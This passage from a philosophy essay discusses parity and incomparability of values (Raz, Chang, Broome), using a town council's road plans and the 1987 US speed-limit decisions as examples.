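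Joseph Raz treated this pattern as a sign that two options cannot be compared at all. Ruth Chang disagrees in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) and argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". In one of her examples, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and making one of them slightly more creative would not make him the more creative of the two. Yet both are clearly more creative than a very bad artist. If that artist improved in small steps until he matched Michelangelo, it would be strange if one small step made him impossible to compare with Mozart.

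The same reasoning works for the town. A plan with 40 deaths and a 17-minute trip is clearly worse than A. Removing one death at a time eventually turns it into B, and no single step seems able to make it incomparable with A. Critics reply that arguments by small steps are unreliable, since similar reasoning would show that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap. John Broome instead explains hard comparisons by vagueness. On his view, "better" has no sharp boundary in such cases, and no fourth relation is needed.

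The choice of theory affects what the council should do. If A and B were equal, it could reasonably toss a coin and forget about the matter. If they are on a par, the values still favor different options, and Chang thinks people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option. A council could do something similar by voting to be a town that puts quiet streets first and deciding later cases accordingly.

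Without such a commitment, the council could end up worse off through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose plan A⁻ has the same two deaths as A but an average trip of 20 minutes and 5 seconds. The council could move from A to B, since B is not worse than A, and years later from B to A⁻, since A⁻ is not worse than B. It would then have as many deaths as at the start, but slower trips.

Parity would also weaken the inference that Ashenfelter and Greenstone drew from the 1987 decisions. They assumed that a state that raised its limit valued the hours saved more than the lives lost. But a state that found 55 and 65 mph on a par could have chosen either, so its choice would not set an upper bound on the value of a life. The seven states that kept 55 mph may have had the same values as the 21 that raised their limits.
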